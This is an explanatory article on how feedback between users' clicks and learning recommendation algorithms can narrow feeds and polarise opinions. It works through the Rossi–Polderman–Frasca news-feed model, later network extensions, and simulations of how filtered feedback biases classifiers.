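# Feedback between users and recommendation algorithms as a cause of polarisation

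## How recommendation models learn from choices, and what polarisation means

A recommendation algorithm is software that selects which items a person sees first from a stock too large for anyone to look through. Social media feeds, video sites, online shops and music services all depend on such algorithms. Engineers fit a statistical model to the record of what people clicked, watched or bought to predict what each person will pick next. But people can only pick from what they see, so the record reflects earlier recommendations as well as taste. This creates a feedback loop, in which users' choices train the model and its recommendations shape their next choices.

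Critics have argued since about 2010 that personalised feeds cut people off from opposing views and split societies into camps. Sceptics reply that feeds mostly give people what they would have sought out anyway. Both are claims about causes. Testing them requires understanding how users and recommendation algorithms influence each other, and deciding which of several outcomes "polarisation" means.

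### Once round the loop

For example, a reader named Ana might open a news app with room for two articles on its first screen. The app's model estimates the chance that she will click on each topic: football 30 per cent, local news 25, cooking 20 and science 18. The app shows the top two, football and local news. Ana clicks on the football article and skips the other. The app then retrains the model, which means updating it on the choices users made from its earlier recommendations. The football estimate rises to 34 per cent and the local news estimate falls to 19, below cooking, so the next day's screen shows football and cooking.

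The estimate for science stays at 18 per cent. Ana might love science articles, but the app has never shown her one, so it has no click or skip to correct the estimate with. Chance also affects the estimates. If the phone had rung before Ana clicked, the football estimate would have dropped, and the next few screens would have looked different. The effects of such accidents may fade. If they last, and people with the same starting tastes end up in different places because of early chance events, the process shows path dependence.

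### What the model predicts, and from what

Platforms want returning users and advertising revenue, but neither goal determines which post a feed should show first. So they use engagement, the recorded actions that a feed's operators train it to predict or increase, such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan explains that engagement is attractive because every post yields feedback at once, whereas nobody can trace one post's effect on long-term satisfaction. The results depend on which action a platform chooses. Ranking videos by click-through rate filled YouTube with clickbait thumbnails, so in 2012 it switched to expected watch time.

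X, formerly Twitter, combines many actions into one number. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the code that the company released in 2025. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each, and a weighted sum gives the base score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

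In its description of a later version, X (2026) also lists blocking, muting and reporting among the predicted actions. These actions have negative weights, so posts that are likely to provoke them rank lower.

The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while a more quarrelsome post has chances of 4 and 3 per cent. If likes and replies count equally, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 against 0.07. In 2023, a blog post that Bekavac and Mayer cite reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With that weight, the quarrelsome post ranks higher, with 0.85 against 0.37. Outsiders do not know the current values. The audit found 30 weights in the released code, but all default to zero because X sets the real values when the system runs.

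Most systems draw on other people's behaviour to estimate these probabilities. Collaborative filtering means recommending to a user what people with similar past choices chose. In a toy example of Narayanan's, every video is funny, informative or both, and every user likes one or both of these qualities. The users' past reactions form a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each video, and the two qualities create a pattern in it. Matrix factorisation recovers this pattern from the grid alone, without labels such as "comedy", and uses it to predict how users would react to videos they have not seen. Narayanan notes that algorithms can pick up age, gender and race as a by-product of looking for patterns in behaviour, and political leaning ought to be no harder to infer. The individual predictions are still poor. By Narayanan's 2023 figures, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended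 posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

A feed that showed only its top-scoring items would never collect data on Ana's response to science content. The usual remedy is exploration, which means making some recommendations partly at random so that the system learns about content it would not otherwise show. TikTok (2023) tells users that they may see a video with no apparent link to their expressed interests, and that this is intentional. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, also writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that the novel item replaces something the user would probably have liked more at that moment. Even feeds that explore a lot therefore show mostly familiar material.

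Retraining can be almost continuous. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, though the product it names is BytePlus Recommend. The system logs each click or like, matches it to the data used to make that recommendation, and trains on the pair. It updates the live model's parameters at intervals of minutes. Older designs collect data for a while and then train in batches, so a choice takes longer to affect the feed.

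### From echo chambers to a loop

Concern about polarisation predates most of these algorithms. According to *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "echo chamber" in a 2009 account of politics to describe how people who mainly meet opinions like their own become surer of what they already believe. In the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser predicted that personalised search and feeds would isolate people intellectually and fragment society. In Pariser's best-known example, two people searched Google for "BP", and one got investment news while the other got news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The journalist Jacob Weisberg tried something similar that year with five people of differing politics and found only minor differences, none of which seemed to follow ideology. Both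 tests involved too few people to be conclusive.

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, restated the worry as a loop. Sunstein's claim runs in one direction, from what people see to what they think. Pariser did describe firms tuning their selections to fit each user, but he emphasised how the selections affected people. In the 2025 account, users' choices become the data that train the recommender, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. Social media has two such loops, one through posts and the other through the accounts that the platform suggests following. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that librarians and television advertisements influenced people too, but they see recommenders as different in their scale and speed, and in the record that every recommendation and choice now leaves. Researchers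 seldom get to see that record. The datasets open to them typically contain users' choices but not the recommendations that came before, or how often the platform retrained its model.

### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

Pariser's term has since acquired a narrower meaning. Jiang and colleagues use "filter bubble" only for a narrowing of what the system shows a user, regardless of how the user responds. They use "echo chamber" for the reinforcement of a user's interest or opinion by repeated exposure to similar content. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) quotes a stricter definition by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which an echo chamber is a social structure that has actively excluded and discredited outside voices. Repeated exposure can reinforce an opinion without such a structure.

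Opinion polarisation is the movement of a whole population's opinions towards opposed extremes. Affective polarisation is dislike of political opponents as people. Researchers usually measure it by asking survey respondents how warmly they feel towards the other side. Homogenisation means that users' choices become more alike, which can happen while each user's own range of choices narrows.

Each of these can occur without some of the others. For example, four townspeople might start with views on a new tram line of −0.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.4, on a scale from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for).

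| What the feed shows | The four a year later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each person gets articles from their own side only | Views unchanged | Filter bubble without opinion polarisation |
| Everyone gets the same even mix, but believes only the agreeable half | −0.8, −0.6, +0.6, +0.8 | Opinion polarisation without a filter bubble |
| Everyone gets the same even mix | Views unchanged, but warmth towards the other camp falls from 50 to 20 out of 100 | Affective polarisation without opinion polarisation |
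| Everyone gets the same few popular articles | Views unchanged; all four now read the same things | Filter bubble and homogenisation without polarisation |

An echo chamber need not polarise a town either. If all four had started at +0.2 and favourable articles had moved them to +0.8, every opinion would have become stronger, but there would still be no opposed camps.

Simulations that start from real records also show that these outcomes can occur separately. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, ran eight recommendation methods for 24 simulated months on purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. In both cases, individual users came to concentrate on fewer favourites. The Amazon shoppers also grew more alike, which is homogenisation, while the average similarity among Last.fm listeners fell very slightly.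 The simulation cannot show polarisation of any kind because it contains no political opinions.

### The three links of the loop

Anyone who models the loop has to specify how users choose, how the system learns, and whether exposure changes the user. Jiang and colleagues set this out in compact notation. At step t the system shows a set of items aₜ to a user whose interests are μₜ. The user responds with feedback cₜ, and the system holds a model θₜ. Then:

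- cₜ depends on the user's interests μₜ in the items aₜ;
- the next model θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ, aₜ and cₜ;
- the user's next interests μₜ₊₁ may depend on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ.

The line for cₜ represents selective choice, a user's tendency to pick one type of content more often than another when the feed offers both. Modellers specify this line in different ways. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, a user follows the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and then picks from its top 20 items, favouring those with high scores. The rest of the time, the user chooses unaided from a separate set of candidates. For the learning link, their model retrains once a month, much less often than at ByteDance.

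Most of the disagreement is about the last line. Preference drift is a change in what a user likes caused by what the user was shown. In a simple version from Jiang and colleagues, interest in an item goes up after a click and down if the item appears and the user ignores it. A modeller can also leave drift out and hold μ fixed. The system still learns from responses to its own selections, so the feed may narrow even though the user's tastes have not changed. A narrowing feed is therefore weak evidence that a user's preferences have changed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) adopts a classification by Pagan and colleagues that separates these cases. In a "model" feedback loop, only recommended items receive feedback, which skews the training data. In an "individual" feedback loop, users change their preferences in response to what the system suggests.

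### Algorithmic polarisation and the feed it is measured against

In the tram example the average supporter and the average opponent start 0.6 apart. Suppose that after a year on a learning feed the gap is 1.0. Some of the increase may come from the feed, and some from a bitter council election that would have divided the town in any case. Algorithmic polarisation is the part that would be absent if the same people had used a feed that did not learn from their choices:

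algorithmic polarisation = polarisation with the learning feed − polarisation with the counterfactual feed

The size of the algorithmic part depends on which feed researchers use as the counterfactual. If the gap reached 1.0 on the actual feed and would have reached 0.9 on a chronological feed, the algorithmic part is 0.1. If it would have reached only 0.7 on a random feed, the algorithmic part is 0.3. The results differ because a random feed ignores the user's tastes, while a chronological feed keeps the accounts that the user follows. Researchers can also use a model that engineers have stopped retraining. It keeps everything it had learned up to that day, so the comparison isolates the effect of further learning.

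Pedreschi and colleagues describe a large experiment that Huszár and colleagues ran at Twitter. One group saw posts from the accounts they followed in reverse-chronological order, while another had the personalised timeline. The experiment measured how far political messages spread, not users' opinions. The feedback loop may affect even a chronological feed, since the platform could have suggested some of the accounts that users follow.

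Comparing users before and after, without a counterfactual, can get the direction of a recommender's effect wrong. Barlacchi and colleagues report that individual users' range narrowed over time at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody takes a recommendation. Yet at the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who relied most on recommendations spread their listening more evenly than those who ignored them. Someone who watched only the adopters would blame the recommender for a narrowing that was greater without it. It is less clear how far this applies to real listeners, because the unaided users were also simulated, and two fifths of the items they chose from were their own past favourites, which builds in a good deal of repetition.

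*Social Physics* (2026) describes recommenders on real platforms as large-scale interventions that often have no untreated control group. All tests that separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's therefore need a substitute for that group.

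## A worked model of one reader and one learning news feed

A mathematical model can easily supply the missing control group. A modeller can simulate the same reader with a feed that learns from clicks and with one that picks articles at random, then measure the difference. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) does this for one person reading about one issue. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and many later models of the feedback loop build on it.

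### The rules

The reader holds an opinion o about an issue such as immigration, somewhere between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly in favour). At each step a news aggregator recommends one article, whose position p is either +1 or −1, with nothing in between. The opinion then becomes

o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and none is negative, so the new opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinion, the current opinion and the article's position. The starting opinion o(0) acts as an anchor because it contributes a share α to every update, however long the reader uses the feed. Rossi and colleagues adapted this rule from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how people absorb other views while holding on to their own.

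The reader also decides whether to click on the headline:

chance of a click = 1/2 + o·p/2

A neutral reader clicks on half of the articles of each kind. A reader at 0.30 clicks on 65 per cent of +1 articles and 35 per cent of −1 articles. This is selective choice, and psychologists would call the tendency behind it confirmation bias.

The feed cannot observe the reader's opinion. It counts how often it has recommended each position and how many clicks each has received. It begins by showing one article for each position, in random order. It then compares the two click rates and shows the position with the higher rate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. If the rates are equal, it picks each with probability 0.5. ε sets the amount of exploration. At ε = 0.5, clicks do not affect what the reader sees, and this random feed is the counterfactual feed.

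Computer scientists call this kind of task a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler has two machines and wants to find out which pays better without wasting many coins on the worse one. In slides for a later talk on the model, Rossi and colleagues point out that the feed's task is more complicated because its reward depends on the reader's opinion, which depends on the articles the feed has already shown.

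### Where the opinion settles

The main worked case has α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15, o(0) = 0.30 and ε = 0.05. In simulations of 1,000 steps, one of two positions came to dominate the recommendations. Rossi and colleagues calculated the expected opinion separately for the runs dominated by each position, because an average over all runs would not describe either kind.

Suppose that +1 articles have the better click rate. The feed shows +1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, so the average position is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, or 1 − 2ε in general. The expected opinion stops moving at the value o* that the update rule leaves unchanged:

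o* = α·o(0) + β·o* + γ(1 − 2ε)

Since 1 − β = α + γ, this rearranges to

o* = [α·o(0) + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ) = (0.045 + 0.135) / 0.30 = 0.60

If −1 articles lead instead, the average position is −0.90, and

o* = (0.045 − 0.135) / 0.30 = −0.30

Under random recommendation the average position is zero, which leaves 0.045 / 0.30 = 0.15.

On average, the opinion gets there quickly. Each article removes 30 per cent of the expected remaining distance, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten articles. In any one run, the opinion keeps jumping around the average. It climbs towards 0.65 during an unbroken series of +1 articles, but a single −1 article then knocks it down to about 0.35, and the climb starts again.

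The random feed halves the reader's original lean, from 0.30 to 0.15, because an even mix of articles pulls towards zero as strongly as the anchor pulls towards 0.30. If +1 articles dominate, the reader ends up 0.30 above the starting opinion but 0.45 above the random-feed counterfactual. If −1 articles dominate, the reader ends up at −0.30, which is 0.45 below the counterfactual. In that case the reader has changed sides but is no more extreme than at the start.

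The two outcomes lie 0.90 apart. In general, the gap is 2γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ), which does not depend on the reader's starting opinion, o(0). A thousand identical readers, all starting at 0.30, could therefore split into camps around 0.60 and −0.30, with no initial disagreement for the feed to amplify.

### How chance picks the side

The first two articles are often enough to put one position ahead. If the +1 article comes first, the reader clicks on it with probability 0.65, and the opinion rises to 0.405 with or without a click. The reader then clicks on the −1 article with probability of about 0.30. In the reverse order, the −1 article lowers the opinion to 0.105 before the +1 article arrives. Averaged over the two orders, the +1 position has more clicks after two articles in 41 per cent of cases, the −1 position has more in 13 per cent, and the rest are ties.

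One reader from the 13 per cent skipped the +1 article, perhaps because the story was already familiar, and clicked on the −1 article. The feed now shows −1 articles 95 per cent of the time, and two more of them push the reader's opinion below zero. From then on the reader prefers −1 articles. The feed's estimate was wrong when it formed, but the recommendations based on it have made it correct. The model therefore shows path dependence, since a second reader with the same starting opinion and weights who happened to click the other way moves towards 0.60.

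A false start can correct itself. In one of the published simulations, −1 articles dominate at first and +1 articles take over later. But a lead can last only if the settled opinion has the same sign as the leading position, because otherwise the other position would collect more clicks. Both outcomes are therefore possible only when

−(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) < o(0) < (γ/α)(1 − 2ε)

In the worked case the limits are ±0.90, so all but the most committed readers could end up on either side. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, the limits shrink to ±0.45. Using these weights, Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of a range of starting opinions, and the results matched the limits closely. Readers with stronger prejudices got a feed that agreed with them almost every time. In this model, path dependence is a risk for people whose anchor is weak compared with the pull of the news.

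The derivation assumes that one position leads from the third article onwards. The simulations suggest that this is a good approximation, but the slides list justifying the assumption as an open problem.

### Why clicks and distortion rise together

When +1 articles dominate, the opinion averages 0.60, so the reader clicks on 80 per cent of +1 articles and 20 per cent of −1 articles. The expected click rate is

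0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

When −1 articles dominate and the opinion averages −0.30, the rate is

0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.635

A random feed has an average click rate of 0.5 whatever the reader thinks, because a stronger opinion adds as many clicks on one kind of article as it removes from the other.

In the +1 case, then, learning adds 0.27 clicks per article. Part of this gain comes from matching articles to the reader's existing taste, and the rest from changing that taste. If the opinion had stayed at 0.15, its level under the random feed, while the feed showed 95 per cent +1 articles, the click rate would have been 0.5675. Matching therefore accounts for 0.0675 of the gain, and the shift in opinion for the other 0.2025, or three quarters.

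In the −1 case, matching works against the feed. With the opinion at 0.15, a diet of mostly −1 articles would earn 0.0675 *fewer* clicks per article than a random one. The feed still comes out 0.135 ahead, because the same shift of 0.45 adds 0.2025. The general formula for the gain has the same two parts:

gain = ± ½ · α/(α + γ) · o(0) · (1 − 2ε) + ½ · γ/(α + γ) · (1 − 2ε)²

The plus sign applies when +1 articles dominate. The distortion, meaning the distance from the random-feed opinion, is γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ) in either direction. The second part of the gain is this distortion multiplied by (1 − 2ε)/2, so every increase in distortion brings more clicks. Strong opinions make clicks easy to predict, so a feed that moves a reader towards an extreme makes the reader more predictable. The feed's rule only compares two click rates and does not refer to persuasion.

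The comparison also does not guarantee the most clicks. A feed stuck with −1 articles has a click rate of 0.635, but could reach 0.77 with the same person. Its occasional +1 articles do not reveal this, because the reader's opinion is now around −0.30 and they click on only 35 per cent of those articles. Exploration measures how the reader responds after this feed has shaped their opinion, so it gives no direct information about how they would respond after a different feed.

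### Why the distortion counts as the feed's

The reader clicks selectively but gives every article the same weight γ when updating their opinion, whether they click or skip it, agree or disagree with it. Selective clicking can affect the opinion only by changing the counts, which in turn change which article comes next. Setting ε = 0.5 removes this effect. The reader still clicks selectively, but the expected opinion settles at 0.15, as it would for a reader who clicked at random. Any departure from 0.15 must therefore come from lopsided recommendations, so the whole distortion counts as algorithmic.

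Rossi and colleagues give this as the more compelling reason for assuming that headlines persuade even readers who don't open the articles. They also cite the psychologist Shelly Chaiken, whose work suggests that people often change their minds based on little information and superficial judgements. They argue that the assumption is conservative because a reader influenced only by the articles they opened would end up with a stronger bias.

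### Turning exploration and persuasion up and down

Changing ε while keeping the reader the same gives the following long-run averages.

| ε | Opinion if +1 dominates | Click rate | Opinion if −1 dominates | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.81 | −0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.525 |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

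More exploration reduces both the distortion and the clicks, but the clicks fall faster. To halve the distortion from 0.45 to 0.225, the platform must raise ε to 0.275. In the +1 case, this shrinks the gain over a random feed from 0.27 to 0.084, a loss of more than two thirds. Above ε = 0.35, the −1 outcome no longer sustains itself, so path dependence disappears, though some distortion remains.

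Adjusting ε only moves the platform along a fixed curve relating gain to distortion. Combining the formulas for the two eliminates ε and leaves a relation that depends on the reader's weights and starting opinion. In the worked case, the gain at distortion d is 0.15d + d². Rossi and colleagues simulated a similar reader with 17 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.5, and the results lay close to the predicted curve.

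The curve is different for a more persuadable reader. In the next table, β stays at 0.70 and ε at 0.05, while weight shifts from the anchor to the article.

| α | γ | Random feed | If +1 dominates | If −1 dominates | Click rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | cannot last | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.725 and 0.545 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.77 and 0.635 |
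| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.70 | 0.86 and 0.815 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.905 and 0.905 |

The feed mostly detects the existing opinion of a reader who has a strong anchor. It gets the most clicks from a reader without one and also changes that reader's opinion the most, and it gets equally many clicks whichever side it favours.

### If only the articles people open persuade them

Whether the headline assumption is conservative depends on what happens to a reader's opinion when they skip an article. The opinion could stay where it was. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a skipped article instead has no influence and the opinion drifts back towards its starting point. Applying each rule to the worked case gives these approximate averages.

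| What persuades | Random feed | If +1 dominates | If −1 dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every headline | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Opened articles; opinion otherwise stays put | 0.30 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Opened articles; opinion otherwise drifts back | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.11 |

Opinions become slightly more extreme if they stay put after a skipped article, as Rossi and colleagues expected, but milder if they drift back. In both variants the random feed no longer pulls the reader towards the middle. The reader opens mostly agreeable articles, and the mix they read averages out at their own opinion, so selective choice alone keeps them at 0.30. The algorithmic part of the +1 outcome therefore falls from 0.45 to 0.34 or 0.28. The feed still distorts opinions and two outcomes are still possible, but the effect can no longer be attributed cleanly to the feed.

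The rule for skipped articles also determines whether readers can protect their opinions by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that people who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion, and that people who cut back only when they notice a drift can keep it within a limit they choose. In the original model, skipping an article does not protect readers, because the headline has already influenced their opinion.

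### If the anchor goes, or the articles are less extreme

Frasca has since worked on a version without an anchor. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, measure opinions from 0 to 1 and show content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Users who start between 0.5 and 0.7 all move to 1, and those between 0.3 and 0.5 all move to 0. The anchor in the original model limits how far opinions move, but distortion occurs with or without it. Path dependence does not occur in the new version, because the feed responds to the opinion itself instead of inferring it, possibly wrongly, from clicks, so the side a user starts on determines the outcome.

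The trade-off between clicks and distortion also appears here. When De Pasquale and colleagues mixed in random content, polarisation and engagement both fell, on average over 200 simulated trials. They describe random mixing as crude. A ranking system could lose fewer clicks by choosing articles that offer a new viewpoint but suit the reader in other respects, such as subject or style. The Rossi model cannot represent this option, because its articles have no property except their position.

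De Pasquale and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it enrages them. If the reader in the Rossi model clicked more on opposing articles, the feed would show more of them, and the loop would pull the reader's opinion towards the middle. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on the click rule. The reader might still come to dislike opponents more, but the model has no variable for this affective polarisation.

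The click rule matters again once articles can take moderate positions. Under Rossi's rule, a reader at 0.30 clicks on 65 per cent of +1 articles but would click on only 54.5 per cent of articles at 0.30, so the feed would still recommend +1 articles even if it had moderate ones. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, allow any position and assume instead that people respond best to content closest to their own view. Opposed camps are then no longer the natural result, and in their example with 5,000 simulated users, opinions gathered towards the centre of the range of recommended content.

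Path dependence still occurs in their model. If the feed never explores after its first random recommendation, it repeats that recommendation forever, and with the weights in the worked example each user settles halfway between their anchor and that recommendation. If starting opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve, the final distribution of opinions approaches the initial one as the anchor's weight approaches zero. A survey that compared only the two distributions would then show no effect, even though individuals had typically moved by 1.4 times the initial standard deviation.

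Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, also spread content over a range of positions, and their feed accounts for likes, watch time and popularity. In their simulations, feeds with many positions had little effect on opinions. When there were few positions, adding neutral content reduced polarisation. Populations that started neutral were more prone to polarise than those already divided. The original formula gives a similar result for readers whose feed agrees with them. With the worked weights, a neutral reader moves by 0.45, and a reader who starts at 0.80 moves by only 0.05.

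### From one reader to a network

Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that a model of a single user leaves out friends and collaborative filtering. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) extended the model to several people who influence one another. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) added multiple topics and asked what a platform should recommend to account for polarisation as well as engagement. Their feed minimises an objective function that falls when recommendations agree with opinions, which stands in for engagement. The function rises with extreme opinions, strong recommendations, and departures from where opinions would settle without the feed.

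A well-behaved solution exists if

(penalty on departures) + (penalty on extremes) > (reward for engagement)² / (4 × penalty on strong recommendations)

where each term is the least favourable value across users and topics. If the two penalties on the left add up to 1 and the penalty on strong recommendations is also 1, the engagement reward has to stay below 2. Because the reward enters as a square, doubling it requires four times as much penalty on the left. Beyond the limit this guarantee lapses. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, give examples in which the supposedly optimal feed makes opinions unstable, or in which no optimal feed exists. Runaway opinions are partly an artefact, since these equations do not confine opinions to the range from −1 to +1. But they do show that a modest-looking change in what a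 platform rewards can turn a stable system into an unstable one.

*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) shows how to construct the feed for weights within the safe range. The best policy may require everyone's opinions to make a recommendation to anyone, so the paper also presents less demanding policies that use only part of the network. All three papers assume that the feed can observe opinions directly, so they leave out the step that produces path dependence in the original model, where the feed has to estimate an opinion from a handful of clicks.

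None of this work shows how large the distortion is for real readers. Its size depends on the ratio of γ to α, and the values in the worked case are illustrative. In their slides, Rossi and colleagues call the model "conceptual" and hard to fit to data, partly because real platforms are far more complicated.

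## What retraining on filtered choices does without persuading anyone

In the model by Rossi and colleagues, every article moves the reader's opinion a little. A feed can also narrow while tastes and opinions stay fixed, because the system gets no feedback on items it does not show. This is what kept science articles off Ana's screen.

### Errors the system can and cannot correct

Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, reduce recommendation to a single question about each item: would this user like it? If h stands for the current model, the system shows item x next with probability

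p(x | h) = (1 − ε) · p_seen(x | h) + ε · q(x)

Here ε is the share of recommendations made at random, so ε = 1 gives a random feed, and q(x) is the chance of drawing x from the catalogue without any filter. p_seen is proportional to predicted relevance, the model's estimate of the probability that the user would like the item. Suppose four films have predicted relevance of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 2.0, so with no random recommendations the system shows the films with probabilities of 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent. If a fifth of recommendations are random, the probabilities become 41, 29, 17 and 13 per cent.

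Now suppose the user would hate the film rated 0.9 and love the one rated 0.2. The system soon shows the 0.9 film, records the dislike and lowers its estimate. It takes longer to reach the 0.2 film. If it always shows its top choice, which is the extreme case that Sun and colleagues analyse, it will not show that film while any higher-rated one remains. Because the system gets feedback only on films it shows, over time it removes the films the user dislikes from the set it predicts the user will enjoy, but adds few of the films it wrongly left out.

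Nasraoui and Shafto (2016) had made this argument four years earlier in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*. They compared the filter to confirmation bias in people, who tend to look for evidence where they expect it to support them. They also distinguished the human's blind spot, which contains items the person is unlikely to see, from the algorithm's blind spot, which contains items the system is unlikely to receive a response to. If someone watches every suggested documentary but never rates one, the documentaries are only in the algorithm's blind spot, because the system has no ratings to learn from.

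To work out where the process ends up, Nasraoui and Shafto borrowed mathematics from research on language evolution, in which each generation learns a language from the previous generation's sentences. If each new model learned only from the latest round of data, the system would settle on a mixture of its starting assumptions, with weight ε, and the filter's effect, with weight 1 − ε. A small amount of exploration would then have only a small influence, however long the system ran. Real systems usually keep older data too, which gives exploration more time to have an effect.

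Exploration uncovers hidden items faster when the model generalises well. If 5 per cent of Ana's recommendations are random across her four topics, a science article turns up about once in 80 recommendations, even if the app never shows one otherwise. A particular item in a catalogue of 1,000 turns up at random only once in 20,000 recommendations. Exploration can therefore correct the estimate for a whole topic fairly soon, if a click on one science article raises the estimates for others. It does little for an item that resembles nothing else. Nasraoui and Shafto suggest either loosening the model's boundary between relevant and irrelevant items after training or adjusting which items the system selects for feedback during training.

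### Two hundred rounds with a truthful user

Sun and colleagues tested the argument in simulations. They generated 2,000 artificial items, half of which the user liked, and described each item by two numbers. A simple statistical classifier started with 100 labelled examples of each kind. In each of 200 rounds, the system chose an item, the user gave a truthful response and the classifier updated itself. Sun and colleagues ran the whole process 40 times and compared three ways of choosing items:

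- Filtering favoured items with high predicted relevance, with ε set to zero.
- Random choice ignored the predictions.
- Active learning, a standard technique for training a classifier on few examples, chose the items about which the classifier was least certain.

The classifier draws a boundary between items it predicts the user will like and items it predicts the user will dislike. Under filtering, the number of test items on the liked side fell by 1.96 standard deviations. Active learning and random choice produced no significant shift, with effect sizes of 0.03 and 0.00. The size of the filtering effect is less certain than its direction, because a later comparison in the same paper found an effect of 3.09 under the same settings. That comparison also found a small but significant effect of 0.24 for active learning.

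The shift probably comes from the unrepresentative sample. Wrong labels cannot explain it, because the user always responded truthfully. The naive Bayes classifier summarises the liked items by their average and spread. Filtering mostly supplies liked items that the classifier already classifies with the most confidence, which lie far from the boundary. The average then moves away from the boundary and the spread shrinks, so the classifier misclassifies borderline items that the user would like.

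An effect size in standard deviations does not show how many items a user misses. To measure this, Sun and colleagues counted hidden relevant items, which are items the user would like but the classifier gives less than a 50 per cent chance of being liked. In the artificial data, about 7 of the 200 relevant items used for this check (3.5 per cent) were hidden before the first recommendation, and 4 per cent were hidden after filtering. The increase was statistically significant, but on these figures it amounts to about one item in 200.

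The hidden share was much larger in data from MovieLens, a film-rating website run for research. Sun and colleagues took one user who had rated more than 2,000 films, counted ratings above 3 out of 5 as likes, and described each film by its genres. After 200 rounds, filtering had hidden 75 per cent of the relevant test films.

The contrast probably reflects how well the features predict taste. The two kinds of artificial item barely overlap, and the initial classifier sorted 98 per cent of them correctly. Genre is a much poorer guide to which films a person will like, so many of the 75 per cent may have been hidden from the start. A "hidden" film could still appear far down a long list if, say, it had a 45 per cent chance of being liked. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other heavy raters. Filtering increased the hidden share for all of them, whereas random choice and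 active learning increased it for some and reduced it for others. But these people had each rated more than a thousand films, and a system would have far less data on a typical user.

When Sun and colleagues started the classifier with ten times as many examples of one kind as of the other, many more items changed sides during the 200 rounds, whichever selection rule they used. Websites can create this imbalance by asking new users to rate well-known items, which most people like.

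### Users who respond to only some items

Real users do not respond to everything they see. Sun and colleagues model the decision as a comparison of two values:

chance of responding = value of responding / (value of responding + value of ignoring)

If ignoring an item is worth three times as much to a user as responding to it, the user responds a quarter of the time. An angry customer may get more out of responding than a contented one, so the responses may not be a fair sample of opinion. Sun and colleagues set the probability of a response directly in the simulations. The table gives the effect sizes under filtering.

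| Chance of responding | Shrinkage of the predicted-liked set | Growth of the hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.09 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1% | not significant | not significant |

At a 1 per cent response rate, the classifier receives about two responses in 200 rounds and hardly changes. Responding less therefore limits the narrowing only because the classifier roughly keeps its initial boundary, whether or not it was accurate. More responses brought the boundary closer to the truth under random choice but took it further away under filtering.

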